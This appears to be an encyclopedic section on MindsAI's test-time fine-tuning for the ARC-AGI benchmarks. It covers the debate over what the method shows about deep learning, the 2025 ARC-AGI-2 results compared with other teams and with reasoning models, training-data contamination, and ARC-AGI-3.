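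The jump from 9% to 47.75% overstates the effect of tuning, because the 9% comes from a single greedy answer to the untransformed task, while the 47.75% also benefits from voting and a second attempt. N8Programs gives no score for voting alone. The model card shows that the untuned model improved with more pretraining, solving 0.75% of the tasks after 100 million tokens and 5.1% after 1.13 billion. But it gives no tuned scores for those earlier versions, so it doesn't show whether long pretraining makes TTFT more effective.

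The tiny transformer does narrow down what kind of pretraining is necessary. Its vocabulary has only 19 tokens, too few to represent English or program code. Cole and Osman reported that training on both improved their model, and they may well be right, but a model can evidently reach about 50% on the public tasks without either.

### What the results mean for deep learning

Cole and Osman present their results as a vindication of deep learning. The "baby" in their title is the combination of network and optimizer, which they think critics were too ready to discard because networks that were no longer being trained did badly on ARC.

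Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), who run the competition, drew a different lesson. In *ARC Prize 2024*, they credit Cole and Osman with pioneering test-time training on ARC in 2023, but they take its success as evidence that a fixed network is not enough. They argue that such a network can relate a new task to what it saw in training but cannot recombine its knowledge to suit the task. They say that no system that predicts grids with fixed weights scored above 11%.

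That ceiling is too low. A reduced version of Li's grid-writing model, with no TTFT, scored 18% on the private set, and so did Cole and Osman's large model with voting alone. That is still far below the 55.5% that MindsAI reached with tuning, so the correction only slightly weakens the argument.

Chollet and colleagues compare TTFT to program search. A search program makes long combinations of a few general operations, while in their view a pretrained network contains a vast number of specialised operations, which tuning combines in fairly simple ways. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) go further and describe the tuned weights as a program for solving one task, and training as improving that program step by step. Neither report includes an experiment that identifies such a program inside a tuned language model. Liao and Gu found a partial example in CompressARC, whose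 learned input for the coloured boxes contains what amounts to a table matching four colours to four directions.

Both sides agree that MindsAI's network had to change during the test, so much of this dispute is about what counts as deep learning. They disagree more substantially about whether predicting grids is enough. Chollet and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report that the best systems using only grid prediction or only programs scored around 40%, so only a combination of the two could compete for the top score. MindsAI's 55.5% is hard to reconcile with this, because Cole and Osman describe a method that writes grids directly.

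A system can also adapt without changing its weights. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length in text before it answers, scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. In their later report, Chollet and colleagues treat such reasoning as a program written in natural language. This makes o3 consistent with their view, but it also considerably broadens the claim, which now requires only that a system adapt to the task in some way, whether through text or weights.

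### Whether the training defeats the purpose

Chollet designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he intended its tasks to be impossible to prepare for. MindsAI nevertheless prepared on a very large scale, and according to the 2024 report, its pretraining that year included the public evaluation set as well as synthetic data. One can object that a high score obtained this way reflects skill gained from training data and is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. In their later report, Chollet and colleagues make a similar complaint about commercial models, arguing that even a benchmark with secret tasks can reward overfitting if those tasks resemble the public ones closely enough.

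Cole, Osman and Hodel discussed the objection in an interview in June 2024. They had some concerns about whether their method kept to the spirit of ARC, but thought it was promising and could be adapted to similar problems. In the paper, Cole and Osman reply that pretraining does more than leak memorised solutions, because it supplies the basic knowledge and habits a solver needs before it can learn anything from three examples. They add that program search needs the same knowledge, which people build in by hand.

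Their own scores support part of this reply. After pretraining, the base model solved only 5 private tasks without tuning or voting, so stored solutions can hardly account for the 39 it solved with them. The scores don't bear on the point about efficiency. People do well on ARC without training on synthetic grid puzzles, and by Chollet's definition a system that needs a lot of that training is a less efficient learner, however well it adapts afterwards.

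Li and colleagues ask, "Are we cheating by training on 400k synthetic problems?" They answer that their real training data is the 160 solved puzzles from which they generated the rest, so the method needs few examples, though a lot of computing power. That count excludes the vast amounts of text and code used to train the language models that wrote the variations. Li and colleagues concede a related limitation: their system gets its ability from knowledge that people wrote into those 160 solutions, and it does not become a better learner by solving new tasks.

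## The harder ARC-AGI-2 and later work, 2025–2026

MindsAI finished the 2024 competition with 55.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For 2025, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with a much harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The team entered again, with larger models and two new techniques, and took third place with 12.64%.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 rules

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and keeps the old format of demonstration pairs, coloured grids and two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes its grids as larger on average and more colourful, with rules that a solver often has to apply in sequence. The new tasks are also less vulnerable to brute-force search. They are harder for people too, but Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. Other teams' scores fell as steeply as MindsAI's,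 with the ARChitects dropping from 53.5% to 16.53% and Barbadillo from 40% to 6.53%.

Each entry could run for up to 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, about $50 of computing, with no internet access. A run had to cover 240 hidden tasks, which allowed an average of three minutes per task with all four processors working on it. Chollet and colleagues' rules for 2025 also required teams to publish their code before learning their final scores. MindsAI had kept its code private in 2024 but released its solution in 2025. Hugging Face has hosted the team's models and a dataset of 72.3 million rows since November 2025.

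### What MindsAI added

The entry was an ensemble built around two of the large CodeT5 models described earlier, each with about 660 million parameters. TTFT and AIRV remained the core of the method. On MindsAI's model card for the second large model, Cole writes that the team could not have developed either technique without the chips Google provided.

One addition was tokenizer dropout, which Chollet and colleagues list among the entry's ingredients but do not explain. In language modelling, the term normally means randomly varying how the same text is split into tokens. A tokenizer usually joins common runs of characters in a fixed way, so the row 0000 might always reach the model as a single token. With dropout, the tokenizer sometimes skips a join, and the row arrives as 00 and 00, or as four separate zeros. If MindsAI used the technique in this form, it was another kind of augmentation,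 in which the grid stays the same but the model cannot depend on one particular split. Neither the competition report nor Cole's model cards include a score without it, so its effect is unknown.

The other addition, span-corruption refinement, is based on how T5 models learn language. In ordinary span corruption, a program hides stretches of text and the model fills them in. Cole adapted this to ARC answers and added it to the second large model's pretraining. If the correct output is `111 101 111`, the program might change it to `111 1__ 011` so that it resembles a wrong answer. The model receives the puzzle and the damaged grid and has to write out the whole correct grid.

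Cole tried using this skill for a second pass at test time, in which the model corrects its own first answer, but found no improvement. After pretraining, the team therefore used refinement only as an extra training task during TTFT, when the correct outputs of the demonstration pairs are available. The second pass may have failed because random damage looks different from a real mistake. A model that has inferred the wrong rule usually produces a tidy grid that follows that rule. Cole gives no figures for what refinement added as a training task.

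### Third place

ARC Prize's winners' page gives two scores for MindsAI's entry, 12.6% in the prize table and 15.42% in the caption to the team's interview. The higher score comes from the public leaderboard, which during the contest used 120 semi-private tasks that ARC Prize also uses to test commercial models. The lower score comes from the 120 private tasks that decided the prizes. No outside company had handled those tasks, and ARC Prize reported the scores on them once, after the contest had closed.

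| Team | Leaderboard, semi-private | Final, private |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% |
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | none published |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

MindsAI's drop amounts to about three tasks, which could easily be chance with sets of this size. But every team with two scores did worse on the private set. Its tasks may be slightly harder, or the teams may have tuned their systems to the leaderboard over months of submissions. NVARC's leaderboard figure comes from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), which describes it only as a score on hidden tasks.

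### How the higher-scoring teams differed

The winning team, NVARC, was Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of the chip company Nvidia. NVARC's code has three main parts: a pipeline for generating synthetic puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, and an improved Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its answer. The main model had up to four billion parameters, about six times as many as MindsAI's largest. Like MindsAI, NVARC had its model write grids directly and trained it on each test task before it answered, but NVARC trained added LoRA weights instead of the whole network.

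The ARChitects replaced their 2024 model with a masked-diffusion model, which starts with hidden cells and fills them in over several passes, whereas MindsAI's decoder writes from the first cell to the last. The system then feeds its draft back in to refine it, which is close to what Cole had hoped to get from span-corruption refinement. The ARChitects led MindsAI by under four points, or fewer than five tasks, which is too little to show that diffusion works better. NVARC's lead of more than eleven points is harder to attribute to chance.

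The size of NVARC's model may have helped, but size alone is a poor explanation. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues describe a system with only about 200 million parameters that beat MindsAI by almost twelve points on the same 120 tasks. It used LongT5, the same kind of encoder-decoder as in Cole and Osman's paper, and it also trained on each test task. Its score of 27.08% matches Giotto.ai's on the leaderboard, so it is evidently that team's entry.

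Giotto.ai's score rose in steps as the team changed its system:

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Llama model with one billion parameters, after tuning its settings | 5.00% |
| Switch to LongT5 | 7.08% |
| Running on all the hidden tasks instead of half, by mistake | 12.08% |
| "Grokking", or training far beyond the point where the model fits its data | 19.86% |
| Writing grids in more than one order, such as back and forth like a snake | 25.00% |
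| Training on several kinds of exercise, including repairing damaged tasks | 27.08% |

(The mistake in the third row was the earlier use of half the tasks.) The switch from Llama to LongT5 fits Cole and Osman's preference for encoder-decoders, though its gain of two points is weak evidence for that preference. The largest improvements came from longer training and from writing the same grid in different orders, an augmentation that Cole and Osman do not describe in their account of their method. Repairing damaged tasks, which resembles MindsAI's refinement exercise, came with a gain of about two points. That gain may have been luck, because Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from identical runs of NVARC's model had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

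The higher-scoring teams also chose their answers differently. AIRV counts how often each grid appears, while the ARChitects have the model assign each candidate a probability in every orientation and then multiply the probabilities. Suppose the model looks at a puzzle in three orientations and gives grid A probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and grid B probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. A would win a vote because it is more likely in two orientations. But the product for A is 0.0025 and the product for B is 0.054, so the ARChitects' method picks B, which is reasonably likely in all three. NVARC's system inherited this approach, and Giotto.ai used a version of it to rank around 180 candidates per task. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues consider it better than counting. The difference may partly explain MindsAI's lower scores, although nobody has published a test of both methods on MindsAI's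 models.

Chollet and colleagues emphasise NVARC's heavy use of synthetic data. MindsAI's public dataset has 72.3 million rows, while NVARC's model trained on 3.26 million augmented samples, so if data made the difference, it was probably the kind of puzzle rather than the number. NVIDIA says the NVARC team generated its puzzles in stages and broke them down into concepts, which seems well suited to a benchmark whose tasks combine several rules.

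More synthetic data stops helping at some point. Nguyen and Trinh took NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set, and trained it further on 1,920 real tasks. This raised the average to 31.72%, and better use of the four processors brought it to 33.06%. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks and checked that the demonstration pairs ruled out the most similar competing rules. No model trained on those tasks did better than the one trained on real tasks alone.

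### Reasoning models overtake the specialised systems

When ARC Prize announced the 2025 winners, commercial reasoning models already scored well above them on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checks and revises the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% the same month, and by late February 2026 the best score was 84.6%.

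These scores are not comparable with MindsAI's 12.64%. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, without the 12-hour and four-processor limits. ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private tasks because it does not send the private ones to outside companies. The commercial models also cost far more to run. Poetiq's system, for example, cost about 150 times as much per task as the competition entries.

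| System | Score | Cost per task or limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% (private) | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 2026 | 42.4% | $0.45, no time limit |
| Qwen3.8-27B, adapted by Nguyen and Trinh | 44.03% | Contest limits |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, adapted by Nguyen and Trinh | 56.67% | Contest limits |

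The last two rows are the closest to a fair comparison. Nguyen and Trinh ran two openly available reasoning models on the same four processors, for the same 12 hours and on the same semi-private tasks as their improved version of NVARC's model. Both reasoning models comfortably beat the improved version's score of 33.06%. So the commercial models' larger budgets explain part of their lead in 2025, but by late 2026 long reasoning in text had beaten this kind of test-time training even on a small budget.

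The reasoning models needed careful engineering to fit within the limits. Qwen3.8-27B scored 26.81% at first. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the improvement to 44.03% came from how they ran it. They capped the length of its reasoning, gave every test input one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and had the model write a Python program after each answer. They then ran that program on the demonstration pairs as a check. Cole and Osman had conceded that being able to check this way was the great advantage of programs over grids.

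Scores rose much higher in the 2026 competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs, the lab that MindsAI had joined, came second. All the winning systems can run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not describe Tufa Labs' system, so it is unclear whether it still uses any of MindsAI's method.

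### ARC data in the large models' training

ARC Prize suspects that commercial models owe some of their success to having seen ARC data in training. Its evidence comes from tests of Gemini 3 in which the prompt presented grids as plain arrays of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning. ARC's standard display assigns those colours to 3 and 6, and nothing in the numbers would suggest them.

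This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising given how many public tasks, programs and discussions are online. It is not evidence that the data included the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues complain only that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones too closely, a similarity that MindsAI openly benefited from. They cannot tell whether the AI companies exploited the similarity deliberately or how many points it was worth.

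### ARC-AGI-3 and Tufa Labs

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and dropped the format MindsAI had designed its method for. The new benchmark places an agent in a small game with no instructions or stated goal, and the agent has to find out what to do by acting. TTFT cannot work there in its original form because the games supply no demonstration pairs. An agent could still train on its observations, but it would have to gather them itself by playing.

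Tufa Labs' agent StochasticGoose won the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58%, nearly twice the runner-up's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* names Dries Smit as lead developer and Cole as adviser and reviewer. In June 2026, another of the lab's agents won the first milestone prize of the full competition.

Faisal reports that the lab won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, the highest of any commercial model under ARC Prize's standard test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

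Cole's part in this later work is uncertain. *The Benchmark With No Instructions*, Machine Learning Street Talk's July 2026 interview with Tufa Labs' ARC-AGI-3 team, introduces five people, including Smit and the lab's founder, Benjamin Crouzier, but not Cole. Faisal's account of the December results does not mention Cole either.
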